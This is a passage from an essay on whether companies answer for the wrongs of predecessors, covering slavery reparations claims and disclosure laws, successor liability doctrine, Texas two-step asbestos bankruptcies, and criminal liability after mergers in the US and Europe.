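A few plaintiffs said they represented their ancestors' estates. Posner assumed that they did, which gave them standing, but he held that their claims were more than a century too late. Enslaved people could not sue, and southern courts would not have given them a fair hearing after 1865, but he thought some northern courts would have. Lutz (2008), in *The Death Knell Tolls for Reparations*, argues that the court should have more seriously considered extending the deadline, including under a rule that can stop defendants from relying on a deadline when their own conduct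 caused the delay.

One plaintiff, Cain Wall, said he himself had been enslaved in the South until the 1960s. He claimed that some of the companies did business in the area, had reason to know of his enslavement and did nothing, but not that any of them had enslaved him. Posner found that the companies had no legal duty to rescue him.

### The consumer claims and the question of identity

The claims that survived came from plaintiffs who said they had bought goods or services from companies that hid their links to slavery, and would not have bought them if they had known. Posner held that a seller need not reveal everything discreditable about itself but may commit fraud if it lies about its past to keep customers. Sebok (2006), in *A Federal Court of Appeals Revives a Class Action Seeking Compensation*, found the ruling paradoxical because it combined a standard conservative view of the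 slavery claims with a very liberal reading of consumer law.

These claims avoid the problem of time, since the company that lied and the customer who believed it both exist now. They are also worth much less, because the most a customer can lose is about what they paid. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The last activity on the court's record was in 2011, and the Clearinghouse lists the defendants as the winners.

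No claim failed because of corporate identity. Posner described the defendants as "companies or the successors to companies" that had served slaveholders, and didn't discuss the question further. The case ended before anyone had to prove that the defendants were the same companies, so some of them might not have counted as such. Sepinwall (2006), in *Responsibility for Historical Injustices*, points out that replacing every shareholder and employee would not weaken a claim against a corporation, but she calls mergers and acquisitions a "different problem".

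### What the disclosure laws brought out

Legislators got more information out of these companies than the courts did. In 2002 Chicago passed an ordinance that requires every company with a city contract to search its own records, and those of any predecessor, for investments in slavery, profits from it, or insurance policies on enslaved people. The company must swear that it has done so and name any enslaved people or slaveholders it finds, but it does not have to pay anything.

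The House Financial Services Committee's *An Enduring Legacy* (2022) describes similar rules in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and San Francisco, and laws in California and Illinois that cover insurers. Under California's law, New York Life reported that it had written 508 policies on enslaved people under an earlier name. Under Chicago's law, the bank Wachovia reported that one predecessor had owned at least 162 people, and that another, the Bank of Charleston, had accepted at least 529 as security for loans.

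A company's first search for ties to slavery may find little. In 2004 Bank One, which was merging with JPMorgan Chase, amended its Chicago statement twice within a month. In the second amendment, it stated that two old Louisiana banks "probably did business with persons or entities that employed slaves" (Spielman 2004, *Bank One 'probably' dealt with slave businesses*). Seven months later JPMorgan Chase reported that the two banks had accepted about 13,000 enslaved people as security and had taken ownership of about 1,250 of them when borrowers defaulted.

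### From two Louisiana banks to JPMorgan Chase

| Date | What happened | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| 1831 and 1833 | Investors founded Canal Bank and Citizens Bank | |
| 1924 | The two banks merged | The combined business |
| March 1933 | The merged bank failed | Its remaining assets and debts |
| May 1933 | A new bank, the National Bank of Commerce in New Orleans, took over some of the assets | Part of the business, under a new charter |
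| Later | The new bank became part of Bank One | The new bank's business |
| 2004 | JPMorgan Chase bought Bank One | Bank One's business |

The link between the Louisiana banks and JPMorgan Chase is weakest in 1933. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *JPMorgan Apologizes for Predecessor Banks’ Acceptance of Slaves as Collateral* reports that the new bank took only some of the failed bank's assets. If a corporation lasts only as long as its registration, the Louisiana banks ended then. If it lasts as long as its procedures or its succession of staff, whether they survived depends on how many employees and procedures moved to the new bank, which is unclear from the published accounts. The BBC's *JP Morgan admits US slavery links* (2005) also lists a 1931 connection with Chase, a predecessor of today's JPMorgan Chase.

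The failure also makes a claim based on benefit harder. A bank usually fails because it has lost its owners' money, so whatever Canal and Citizens had earned from slavery by 1865 was probably gone by 1933. In 2004, JPMorgan Chase paid Bank One's shareholders for the business. It is difficult to identify any money JPMorgan Chase now holds that came from the 1,250 people.

Wachovia's link to the Bank of Charleston is stronger. That bank combined with others in 1926 to form the South Carolina National Bank, which Wachovia bought in 1991, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia in 2008. The House committee's account of this history includes no bank failure or sale of selected assets. Chicago's rule treats every "predecessor" alike, which is sensible for finding out what happened but obscures a large difference between these two cases.

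JPMorgan Chase nevertheless called Canal and Citizens "our predecessor banks" in a statement quoted in Anderson's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. admits link to slavery*. In January 2005 it apologised and promised $5 million in scholarships for African-American students from Louisiana, according to JURIST's *JP Morgan offers reparations for pre-Civil War slave collateral* (2005). That is about $385 for each person the banks had accepted as security. Some campaigners objected to the offer. Bill Daley, the bank's chairman for the Midwest, refused to comment on their demands, according to Brown Watch's *Reparations leaders rip JP Morgan Chase's scholarship offer*. A few days earlier, he had said in the Chicago Sun-Times that JPMorgan Chase had done more than anyone else to obey the disclosure rule.

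### Aetna, Lloyd's and the Guardian

Aetna apologised in 2000 for insuring slaveholders against the deaths of people they enslaved. Its case is simpler than JPMorgan Chase's because Aetna wrote the policies itself.

Lloyd's of London apologised for its part in insuring slave voyages. *A framework for dealing with corporate legacies of irresponsibility* (Vives-Gabriel, 2025) reports that it also promised to invest in recruiting and promoting Black and minority ethnic professionals. Lloyd's is a market in which separate underwriters take on risks, so it is less clear than in Aetna's case that the institution itself insured anybody.

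The Scott Trust, which owns the *Guardian*, commissioned research in 2020 into links between the newspaper's founders and slavery. After the findings were published in 2023, it apologised, set up a fund for descendant communities connected to the founders, and began a ten-year programme of what it calls restorative justice. The trust was created only in 1936. Its connection with slavery comes from the people whose money started the newspaper, so inherited benefit explains its duty better than continuity with those people does.

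As of 2026, most of the *Guardian* programme is still to come. Promises like Lloyd's look more fragile because they depend on diversity programmes, which Vives-Gabriel notes many companies were abandoning by 2025. He also thinks public support for reparations has been falling since the racial justice protests of 2020.

### Whether today's companies have a duty

Mustafa (2024), in *Corporate Responsibility and Repair for Anti-Black Racism*, argues that American companies owe reparations for the "cultural dehumanization of Blackness", meaning that they have helped make Black people's supposed inferiority part of American culture and have profited from it. They did this by insuring enslaved people as property and, under segregation, by refusing to hire or serve Black people. They do it now by paying Black workers less for the same jobs and investing in private prisons. Mustafa holds that each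 company must repair its own part, even if the government or someone else pays too.

This argument makes succession much less important. A company that is contributing to the harm today need not be the same company as one that existed in 1850, and a company founded in 1990 could owe as much as Aetna. Mustafa adds that companies can't escape older claims by pointing to mergers, since John Locke allowed victims to claim against what a wrongdoer leaves behind. That reasoning works if the buyer received the wrongdoer's property as something like an inheritance, but it works less well for JPMorgan Chase, which bought a business that had bought part of a failed one.

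Mustafa divides responsibility among so many companies by borrowing from cases about DES, a drug doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters later developed cancer but could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, California's Supreme Court let the daughters claim damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that its pills had not caused the harm. If a daughter's losses came to $1 million, a company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000.

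The comparison helps show that a victim need not always identify who caused which harm. But the DES manufacturers sold the same product, and a court could count their sales, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure a company's share of racism in American culture. Mustafa leaves open which companies owe reparations and whether some should be exempt, so the argument supports a general duty better than a claim for a particular sum from any one company.

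Sepinwall writes mainly about nations, and asks how people can be responsible for something their group did before they joined. She rejects the idea that they are responsible because they benefit, since outsiders may also benefit. A customer who buys cheap goods from a polluting factory gains from the pollution, but isn't responsible for it in the way a shareholder is. She also doesn't think feeling proud of the group is enough, since someone who loves France but has never been there may feel proud of it.

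In her own view, a group can make promises, run up debts and answer for its acts only if it lasts, and it lasts only because later members choose to continue it. By continuing it, they take on responsibility for what it did earlier. They can't continue a group and declare it a new one whenever that suits them, because outsiders also have a say in whether it is the same group. When the tobacco company Philip Morris renamed itself Altria, people could reasonably go on treating it as Philip Morris.

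Sepinwall's view seems too hard on junior staff when applied to companies, since a cashier does little to keep a bank going. Philip Pettit and others who hold that groups can be agents can say instead that the bank owes the debt and the cashier does not. But Sepinwall's view fits companies that advertise their age. A bank that puts "founded in 1831" on its website is choosing to continue that history, so it can't consistently disown the part that involved owning people.

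Management research on "historic corporate social responsibility" examines how companies respond when their past comes up. *The Past, History, and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Phillips, Schrempf-Stirling and Stutz, 2020) describes a model in which a company's public standing depends on how legitimate the complaint is and whether the company engages with it adequately. It also discusses a study that found Canada's Hudson's Bay Company was limited in how it could respond to criticism of its treatment of Indigenous people because it had long used its own history in marketing. This research can help predict when companies will apologise, but it doesn't show that they owe anything, since a false accusation can also damage a company's reputation.

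### Legal at the time, and not the main culprits

Arthur, in *Race, Equality, and the Burdens of History*, doubts that successor companies owe reparations. He accepts that a company can be liable even when none of its present staff did anything wrong. But he says these companies acted legally at the time and were neither uniquely nor mainly responsible for slavery, so it isn't clear what duty they failed to meet. He thinks governments are better candidates, because they owe their citizens justice and because they made and enforced the laws that allowed slavery.

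The point about legality is a strong argument against punishment, since courts should not normally punish people for what the law allowed, but it is a much weaker argument against a moral duty to repair. Arthur himself says that ignorance is no excuse for governments, because we now know that slavery denied people their basic rights. If a government can owe repair for passing laws that allowed slavery, it is hard to see why a bank that owned 1,250 people under those laws owes nothing. Some of the conduct may also have been illegal at the time, because the plaintiffs in Chicago alleged that northern companies had broken their own states' laws.

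Sharing responsibility with others usually reduces what a company owes but doesn't cancel it. Arthur's objection is strongest for companies that were only indirectly involved, such as one that sold cloth to plantations among many other customers, and weakest for companies that owned enslaved people. A bank that seized an enslaved family from a borrower wronged that family directly, even if another bank would have done the same.

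Arthur also rejects reparations from governments, because he sees no rational way to choose a baseline for judging the descendants' present position. Without slavery, they might have been born in Africa or to people who came to America freely, and the two comparisons give very different sums. This difficulty affects claims for harm more than claims to an inherited debt.

### Why companies paid, and what their apologies can mean

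None of these companies seems to have calculated its gains and paid that amount. JPMorgan Chase acted after Chicago's ordinance made it search its records, and a year after Norgle first dismissed the descendants' case, so it was probably more worried about its reputation than about losing in court. The timing of the more recent promises also suggests that public opinion mattered a great deal, because a debt from the 1850s was no larger in 2020 than in 2010. The *Guardian*'s owner came closest to acting on a specific debt, since it traced particular communities and directed money to them.

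But a company's motive for paying doesn't settle whether it had a duty to pay. Someone who repays a loan to protect their credit rating still owed the money. The *Guardian* could have had a duty to pay and also wanted to look good.

Apologies are harder to explain than payments, because an apology normally comes from whoever did the wrong. *Who Are “We” to Apologize?* (Wringe 2024) discusses the philosopher Andrew Cohen's view that an apology is an offer to repair a wrong. Companies can make offers, so on this view they can apologise. One objection is that people judge an apology's sincerity partly by whether the speaker feels regret, and few philosophers think a company feels anything. Wringe mentions several replies, including that the feelings of some members can count as the company's own.

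The sincerity of a company's apology is less of a problem if one judges the company by what it does next. An apology from Aetna means more if Aetna also opens its archives and pays for something, whatever its directors feel.

Wringe also suggests that one party can sometimes apologise for another, as parents do for their children, if the two are closely related and something prevents the wrongdoer from apologising. He leaves open how close the relationship has to be. JPMorgan Chase's leaders apologised "for the role that Citizens Bank and Canal Bank played", which sounds more like an apology on behalf of someone else than a confession. Those banks can't apologise themselves, but JPMorgan Chase is only distantly related to them, having bought a company that had taken over part of their business. The statement makes better sense as a public acknowledgement of what the two banks did, with an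 offer to help, than as an apology by the bank that owned the 1,250 people.

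## When a company answers for the debts and offences of one it took over

JPMorgan Chase is connected to the two Louisiana banks through a sale of part of a failed bank's assets, and no court had to decide whether responsibility passed with those assets. Courts often decide such questions when the wrong is more recent. Under the rules of successor liability, the answer depends mainly on how the buyer acquired the business and what kind of claim it faces.

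In the simplest case, there is no successor, and the company still owes what it owed before even if all its staff leave or all its shareholders sell. As Diamantis explains, an American employer also remains liable for crimes that employees committed in the course of their work, even if those employees have since left. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty over its diesel emissions in 2017, the case against it rested on the acts of former officers.

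One company can take over another in three main ways. The first is to buy its shares. The acquired company remains the same legal person with the same debts. The buyer is only a shareholder, so it normally risks no more than it paid for the shares.

The two companies can also merge, in which case the surviving company takes on the debts of both. Under Delaware's statute, it owes them as if it had "incurred or contracted" them itself. Because of the words "as if", a court can make the surviving company pay without finding that it did anything wrong.

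The buyer can instead purchase the other company's assets, such as its factory and brand. In the United States, a buyer of assets normally doesn't take on the seller's debts. The seller still owes them and now has the purchase money to pay them with, so the rule is less unfair to creditors than it sounds. But creditors may go unpaid if the seller gives that money to its shareholders and dissolves.

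### Six tests for a buyer of assets

Suppose Marlow, which makes gas heaters, sells its factory, designs, name and customer list to Kestrel for $2 million in cash. Kestrel agrees to pay Marlow's suppliers but takes on no other debts. It keeps nearly all the staff and goes on selling Marlow heaters. Marlow's founder retires and gets no shares in Kestrel. Marlow then pays the other debts it knows about, gives the rest of the money to its shareholders and dissolves.

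Three people later ask Kestrel for money. A steel supplier has an unpaid invoice from before the sale. A customer has burns from a faulty heater that Marlow made before the sale. A neighbour has discovered that Marlow carelessly let solvent leak into her well.

American courts traditionally recognise four exceptions to the rule that protects Kestrel, and the Supreme Court of California listed them in *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977).

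The first is *agreement*. A buyer has to pay any debt that it expressly or impliedly agreed to take on.

The second exception is *de facto merger*, which covers a deal that is a sale in form but a merger in substance. Diamantis quotes the signs that a federal court in New York used in 1985: the seller's owners become owners of the buyer, the seller soon closes down, the buyer takes on the debts it needs to keep the business running, and the managers, staff, premises and operations stay much the same. The form of payment matters because a seller that receives cash has something its creditors can claim. If the seller instead receives the buyer's shares and passes them to its shareholders, those shareholders still own part of the business, but the creditors have nothing to claim. Only a minority of states accept this exception, and Delaware generally rejects it.

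The third is *mere continuation*, where the buyer is just what one court called "a new hat for the seller". In California, this is much narrower than a test of whether the company is the same. Courts there have applied it only if the buyer paid too little to leave money for the seller's creditors, or if at least one person was an officer, director or shareholder of both companies.

The fourth is *fraud on creditors*. It applies if the seller transferred its assets in order to escape its debts.

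Some courts have added two tests, mainly to help people injured by defective products, though most states have adopted neither. Under *substantial continuity*, a buyer can be liable if the business carries on much as before, even if its owners are entirely new. In *Cyr v. B. Offen & Co.* (1974), a federal appeal court applied this reasoning to a company that had paid a fair price for a dead man's business. Under the *product line* rule, which comes from *Ray*, a buyer that keeps making the same products can be liable for defects in the ones the seller made.

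| Test | Supplier | Burned customer | Neighbour | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Kestrel pays | No | No | The contract also covers injury claims |
| De facto merger | No | No | No | Kestrel pays in shares, which Marlow hands to its shareholders |
| Mere continuation | No | No | No | Marlow's founder becomes a director of Kestrel, or the price is far too low |
| Fraud on creditors | No | No | No | Marlow sells to avoid paying people it knows it has injured |
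| Substantial continuity | Unlikely | Probably | Doubtful | Kestrel closes the factory and hires new staff |
| Product line | No | Kestrel probably pays | No | Kestrel stops making heaters, or Marlow stays in business with money to pay |

Kestrel's continuity with Marlow is the same for all three people, but they get different answers. The town with arsenic in its wells is in the neighbour's position. If a packaging company had bought only the dye company's assets, with no overlap in ownership, the town would probably have to pursue whatever was left of the seller.

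### A fall from a ladder

In March 1969 Herbert Ray fell from a ladder while working in a laundry room at the University of California, Los Angeles. He said the ladder, made by the Alad Corporation, was defective. Alad had sold its factory, inventory, name and goodwill (its reputation and customer relationships) in July 1968 for more than $207,000, and had agreed to dissolve as soon as practical. The buyer set up a new company, which took the name Alad Corporation on the day the old one filed its dissolution certificate.

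The factory closed for about a week to count stock, then reopened with the same workers, equipment and designs. The sales representatives stayed, and the new owners didn't tell them to inform customers of the change of ownership. The former general manager worked as a consultant for about six months.

None of the four exceptions applied. The new company had agreed to fill existing orders but not to pay injury claims. It had paid a fair price in cash, no officer, director or shareholder of the old company held the same position in the new one, and there was no sign of fraud. The court declined to widen the mere continuation exception just because so much else had stayed the same.

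The Supreme Court of California made a new exception for strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The court gave three reasons, which later courts have treated as a three-part test.

The sale left Ray almost no chance of compensation from the original manufacturer. That company had dissolved more than six months before he fell, and it did not have to set money aside for future accidents. Any insurance it carried probably covered only accidents during the policy period.

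The new company could also spread the cost of accidents in place of the old one. Because it had the old designs and staff, it could estimate how many existing ladders would fail, buy insurance and add the cost to the price of new ladders.

Finally, the court thought it fair that a company profiting from the old ladders' reputation should also pay for their defects, because the old Alad could not have had that reputation without being liable for the defects too.

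The last reason resembles Daniel Butt's argument about people who benefit from a wrong, but it leads to a larger debt. On Butt's account, an innocent beneficiary never has to pay more than it gained. Under the product line rule, a company that gained $50,000 from an old brand name could owe an injured worker $1 million.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the old company received a fair price and Ray lost his remedy when the shareholders then took the money. However, the buyer had asked for the dissolution as part of the deal, so it was partly responsible for leaving Ray with nobody to sue. The court contrasted Ray with a child injured nearly three years before a manufacturer sold its business. That manufacturer kept its corporate existence and substantial assets after the sale, so the child could have sued it.

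Later Californian courts have kept the exception narrow. In *Lundell v. Sidney Machine Tool Co* (1987), an appeal court rejected a claim because it did not meet the three-part test. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), a landslide damaged an apartment complex, and the owner sued a company that had bought all the assets of one of the engineering firms that certified the site. The court refused to extend the exception to negligence, so Marlow's neighbour would lose.

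Successor liability also affects the price of a business. Suppose the heaters Marlow has already sold will probably lead to $300,000 of injury claims. If Kestrel won't have to pay them, it might pay the full $2 million for the business, and Marlow's shareholders would keep $300,000 that would otherwise have gone to injured customers. If Kestrel will have to pay them, it should offer about $1.7 million. Marlow's shareholders, whose company made the faulty heaters, then bear the cost even though Kestrel pays the claims. The court in *Ray* similarly argued that without successor liability a seller could receive a windfall.

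This works only if both sides can estimate the claims. If the claims come to $3 million, Kestrel bears most of the loss and may go bankrupt. A cautious buyer might buy only the machines, drop the name and dismiss the staff, even if the business is worth more as a whole. The judges accepted that the ordinary rule makes it easier to buy and sell businesses, but thought protecting people like Ray mattered more. That seems right for a ladder maker with many customers and affordable insurance, but less obvious for a small buyer that can't get insurance for old products.

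### Separating a business from its liabilities

A company can also try to put its liabilities in one company and its business in another. Under ordinary American rules, it usually can't transfer a debt to a spin-off without the creditor's consent. But Texas law lets a company split in two through a "divisional merger" and choose which of the new companies gets each asset and debt. If the company with the debts then files for bankruptcy, lawyers call the whole manoeuvre a "Texas two-step".

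The building products company CertainTeed did this in 2019. From the 1930s to the 1990s it sold pipes, roofing and other products containing asbestos, which can cause the cancer mesothelioma decades after exposure. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026), the company spent about $2 billion on more than 300,000 asbestos lawsuits between 2002 and 2019, and about 60,000 claims were still pending.

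The original CertainTeed ceased to exist and two companies replaced it. One, DBMP, got all the asbestos liabilities, $25 million in cash and a subsidiary worth about $150 million. The other got everything else, including the name CertainTeed, and signed a funding agreement with no upper limit to cover DBMP's asbestos liabilities and bankruptcy costs.

DBMP then filed for bankruptcy. The filing automatically halted the asbestos lawsuits against it, and the bankruptcy court also barred people from suing the new CertainTeed. DBMP wanted to use section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company facing many present and future asbestos claims set up a trust to pay them. A trust can help people who don't yet know they are ill, because earlier claimants can't use up all the money first.

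In the usual successor liability case, such as Ray's, the seller is gone and the victim has to pursue the company that took over its business. After CertainTeed divided itself, the asbestos victims instead had a company that accepted the debts but owned only a small part of the business. IG Farben's shell was in a similar position after the war, though it was the Allies who had broken up IG Farben.

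Michael Herlihy, who had worked for about a decade for a company that sharpened saw blades from a CertainTeed pipe plant, learned in 2023 that he had mesothelioma. He, his wife and the estate of a construction worker who had died of the disease asked to continue their lawsuits in state courts. They argued that DBMP had filed for bankruptcy in bad faith, because it and the new CertainTeed could pay everybody in full.

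In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeal court, ruled against them by two votes to one. The majority held that a company doesn't have to be insolvent to use section 524(g) and found no evidence of bad faith. They wrote that, because of the funding agreement, the split "did not protect one single dollar" from asbestos claims. They stressed that nobody had asked them to decide whether the two-step itself was legal.

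The dissenting judge, Robert King, called the bankruptcy a sham and accused his own court of becoming a "safe haven" for very wealthy corporations. He thought the victims had lost the chance to take their claims before a jury.

The majority's point about money is correct, but a dying claimant also cares about when the money arrives. A company that can delay every trial for years has a much stronger negotiating position, even if it has promised to pay in the end. The majority replied that state courts would be slow too, and that the bankruptcy could be faster if both sides cooperated.

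The bankruptcy of Bestwall, which took on asbestos liabilities from the manufacturer Georgia-Pacific, gives some reason to doubt this. Law360's *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11* reports that claimants were still waiting for settlements almost nine years into the case. Some victims had hoped that putting an independent trustee in charge would speed things up, but a judge refused to do so in August 2026, according to Weston (2026), in *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn for families*.

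Another federal appeal court, the Third Circuit, took a different view in 2023, when it rejected the bankruptcy of LTL, a company Johnson & Johnson had created to hold claims over its talc products. The law firm Thompson Coburn quotes the court's reasoning that LTL was not in financial distress and so had not filed in good faith. Johnson & Johnson's second attempt also failed. In 2025 a Texas judge rejected a third, largely because of problems with the claimants' vote and the number of other parties the plan would have protected.

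Under these rulings, a company that promises its spin-off plenty of money makes the spin-off look too healthy to need bankruptcy, but if it promises too little, the split looks like an attempt to cheat creditors.

DBMP's creditors are also using the second argument. Fraudulent transfer law lets a court undo some transfers that leave a debtor unable to pay its creditors, even if nobody meant to cheat them, unless the debtor received reasonably equivalent value in return. At a hearing in August 2026, the creditors argued that the funding agreement didn't count as value because the law excludes an unperformed promise to "furnish support". Lawyers for the new CertainTeed replied that this phrase refers to personal care, such as looking after a sick grandmother. According to Neifeld's *Critical Texas Two-Step Valuation Question in DBMP Fraudulent Transfer Suit Under Advisement*, no court had decided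 the question before.

The judge, Ashley Austin Edwards, ruled that such an agreement can count as value but that there should be a trial on whether the 2019 split was a fraudulent transfer, according to ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*. On the day she wrote her opinion, claimants asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a two-step bankruptcy lacks good faith. In November 2026 Law360's *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step* said their case depended partly on the disagreement among appeal courts over whether bankruptcy is only for companies in financial distress.

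### Criminal liability after a merger in the United States

Making a successor pay compensation is easier to defend than punishing it. Diamantis begins his article by quoting the Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that "guilt is personal and not inheritable". American courts once applied a similar idea to corporations. They compared a corporation's dissolution to a person's death, and held that dissolution ended any prosecution unless a statute allowed the case to continue.

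Legislatures and courts later moved away from this rule, mostly by borrowing from civil law. State merger statutes transfer a company's "liabilities", and courts have read that word to include criminal ones. In *United States v. Alamo Bank of Texas* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a corporation can't escape punishment by merging with another and taking on its identity.

Diamantis summarizes American law as making successors "always" liable for their predecessors' crimes, but he also describes an exception for asset sales. A buyer of assets inherits criminal liability only in some states, and only if the deal amounts to a merger or the buyer continues the seller's business.

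The law on spin-offs is less clear. Diamantis thinks the original company and the spin-off probably both remain liable, since otherwise a company could decide by contract which part of itself was guilty. After staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron, the firm, by one account, suggested spinning off its Houston office so that the government could prosecute that office alone. The government insisted that the whole firm was responsible.

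Jennings gives an example of successor liability in *The Market for Corporate Criminals*. The chief financial officer of Bankrate, a financial company, had committed accounting fraud. In 2017 Red Ventures, a marketing company, bought Bankrate for about $1.4 billion, knowing about the accounting problems. The Justice Department acknowledged that Red Ventures had no part in the fraud, but the company still had to accept responsibility for it to avoid prosecution.

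Red Ventures gave up $15 million of gains from the fraud, paid $13 million to former Bankrate shareholders and paid a penalty of $15.54 million. The three payments totaled about 3% of the purchase price. Jennings considers the first two just, because they compensated victims and removed a gain Red Ventures would otherwise have kept. The penalty is harder to justify, since by then the officer was in prison and Bankrate's former directors, executives and shareholders had gone.

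One could reply that Red Ventures knew about the problem and could have paid less for Bankrate. If it paid less, the former shareholders effectively bore the penalty. But that would make the penalty a cost of the deal, and it wouldn't show that Red Ventures deserved it.

Jennings also thinks buyers find criminal liability harder to manage than ordinary debts. A buyer can ask the seller to reimburse it for a civil claim, but it can't make the seller take over the stigma and other consequences of a conviction. Fear of those consequences may deter law-abiding companies that would have bought the business and reformed it. Jennings suggests that prosecutors could take the penalty out of the purchase price and spare the buyer. For instance, they might hesitate to impose a large fine on a hospital that had cheated insurers, because patients would suffer. If another company then bought the hospital,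 the sellers could pay the fine from the proceeds.

This would put the cost on the people who owned the business when it was sold. They would have more reason to watch for crimes, though some might have bought their shares long after the crime.

### Economic continuity in Europe

European courts have tried harder to explain why punishing a successor is compatible with the rule that punishment is personal. They usually appeal to economic continuity, meaning the same business carries on even though the legal person that ran it no longer exists.

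The EU Court of Justice used this idea in *Skanska* in March 2019. Finnish asphalt companies had run a cartel between 1994 and 2002, and the city of Vantaa wanted compensation for overpaying. The owners of some of these companies had since dissolved them and taken over their business. Under Finnish law, generally only the legal person that caused the damage was liable, so Vantaa would have had nobody to sue for the dissolved companies' share.

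The Court held that the owners could be liable. EU competition law applies to "undertakings", which are economic units that need not match particular legal persons. The Court had already used this concept to decide who should pay fines, and now applied it to compensation. It reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid liability by restructuring, which would defeat the purpose of the competition rules. *Skanska* concerned damages, so it didn't settle whether a successor can be convicted of a crime.

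*Carrefour France v. France*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in October 2019, dealt more directly with punishment. French authorities had taken action against a Carrefour subsidiary over its treatment of suppliers. During the proceedings, the subsidiary dissolved and its business passed to its only shareholder, Carrefour France, which then had to pay a fine. Carrefour France complained that it was being punished for what another company had done.

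The judges dismissed the complaint as clearly unfounded. They reasoned that after this kind of merger, the old company is not truly "another" in relation to the company that takes it over, which continues its business. They added that applying the rule that punishment must be personal too strictly would let companies escape economic penalties by merging.

Until 25 November 2020, France's highest court for criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, treated a merger as the death of the absorbed company. The French penal code makes people criminally responsible only for their own acts, and the court had long taken this to mean that the surviving company couldn't be convicted of the absorbed company's offences. It changed its position in a case about a 2002 fire at the warehouses of Intradis, a storage company that Iron Mountain had absorbed in 2017, shortly before the trial.

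The court now thought that the comparison with human death was flawed because companies can change their form without being liquidated. In a merger, the business, its assets and its employees' contracts pass to the surviving company. The judges relied on *Carrefour* and on a 2015 ruling of the EU Court of Justice, which had held that the surviving company takes on liability for fines for the absorbed company's offences before the merger.

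At first the new rule covered only mergers of certain kinds of company, but the court extended it in 2024 to French limited liability companies. A court can impose a fine or confiscate property, and the surviving company can use any defence that the old one could have used. The rule applied only to mergers after the date of the ruling, because companies couldn't have foreseen the change. But if the purpose of a merger was to escape prosecution, the surviving company could be punished whatever the merger's date.

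The argument from economic continuity is strongest in a case like *Carrefour*, where a parent absorbs its own subsidiary. It is weaker when a company with 50,000 staff absorbs an unrelated one with 50. The small company's business may continue, but it is a tiny part of the company that is sentenced. Even if the large company now contains the offender, that does not make it the offender.

### Buyers who find an offence and report it

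The US Justice Department has dealt with the same problem by promising leniency to buyers that report what they find. Three lawyers at the firm Steptoe describe its policy in Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* (2026). Under a "safe harbour" that the department announced in 2023, prosecutors will presume that they should not charge a buyer if it meets four conditions:

- It discloses the other company's offence within 180 days of completing the purchase.
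- It cooperates fully with the investigation.
- It fixes the problem within a year.
- It gives up any gains from the offence.

Prosecutors can extend the 180 days in complicated cases. The policy does not protect companies from criminal antitrust charges.

The department first publicly applied the policy in June 2025. White Deer, a private equity firm, had bought Unicat and then discovered that Unicat had broken sanctions and export controls. White Deer reported the violations, and the department declined to prosecute the firm but still took action against Unicat and individuals. The policy therefore distinguishes between the company that broke the law and its new owner.

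As of March 2026 the Trump administration had not withdrawn the safe harbour, and the Steptoe lawyers expected the administration to be at least as generous to buyers as the previous one. They also warn buyers not to rely on the sale contract, because a seller's promise to reimburse the buyer for a fine doesn't stop the government from imposing it.

The safe harbour makes it less risky for a buyer to look for old crimes. It doesn't go as far as Diamantis's proposal to end a successor's criminal liability once it has fixed the fault, because a buyer that fixes the fault without reporting it gets no protection. It also leaves the legal rule in place, so prosecutors decide who benefits, including whether to protect a buyer that discovers a crime as late as day 200.

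### Whether these rules need a theory of identity

The rules about compensation mostly don't depend on the two companies being the same. In *Ray*, everyone agreed that the new Alad had not made the ladder, and the court made it liable anyway. The judges had to explain why this company should pay rather than some other ladder maker with insurance. Its part in the old company's dissolution and its use of the old name were reason enough, and neither implies that the two companies were the same.

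The traditional exceptions for asset sales also give little weight to what philosophers think makes a group agent last. Peter French and Kendy Hess would look at a company's procedures, commitments and ways of making decisions, whereas American judges ask who owns the buyer and how much it paid. Those questions make sense if the judges' main worry is that the same people will keep both the business and the money they owe, but they would be a strange way to find out whether an agent had survived.

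To stop evasion, a court needs some idea of when a change is more than a change of form, which is closer to a question about identity. But the court can often ask about the purpose of the change instead, as in the French court's exception for mergers designed to escape prosecution and the American exception for fraud on creditors. Purpose is hard to prove when a company has several reasons for reorganising. The rule in *Skanska* avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on why the owners wound up the old companies.

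To price a takeover, buyers most need to know the rule on inherited debts before they buy. A theory that companies gradually become different companies could make this harder, because buyers and sellers would have to guess when a court would say the change had happened. A crude rule that every merger transfers every debt makes pricing much easier. But no rule can help buyers price harms that nobody knew about at the time of the sale, as was once the case with many asbestos claims.

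Identity matters most for punishment. If only the offender deserves punishment, a court needs a reason to treat the surviving company as the offender. The risk that companies would otherwise escape punishment is a reason to want such a rule, but it isn't evidence that the surviving company is guilty. The European courts did try to give a reason, arguing that a merged company isn't really distinct from the offender.

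Which company is fined may make less practical difference than it seems. If Red Ventures had kept Bankrate as a separate subsidiary and the government had fined only Bankrate, Red Ventures would still have lost the money through its shares in Bankrate. A conviction is different because it publicly identifies a particular company as having committed a crime, and that company may also lose licences or government contracts. A buyer with a clean record therefore has good reason to object to being convicted, even if it would have borne the fine either way.

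## How new management and compliance reform reduce a corporation's penalty

Even without a merger or a new owner, a company can argue that it has changed by telling prosecutors that the managers behind an offence have left and that new rules would prevent another one. Diamantis would say that a company which removes the fault is no longer the offender, but in practice lawyers use the argument to ask for a lighter penalty.

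Prosecutors may decide not to charge a company that has reformed, or may settle the case on conditions instead of taking it to trial. If a court convicts the company, the judge may impose a smaller fine and supervise the company less closely afterwards. In the United States, reform after the offence strongly influences prosecutors' decisions before trial but counts for little in the formula for the fine.

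### How an American court calculates the fine

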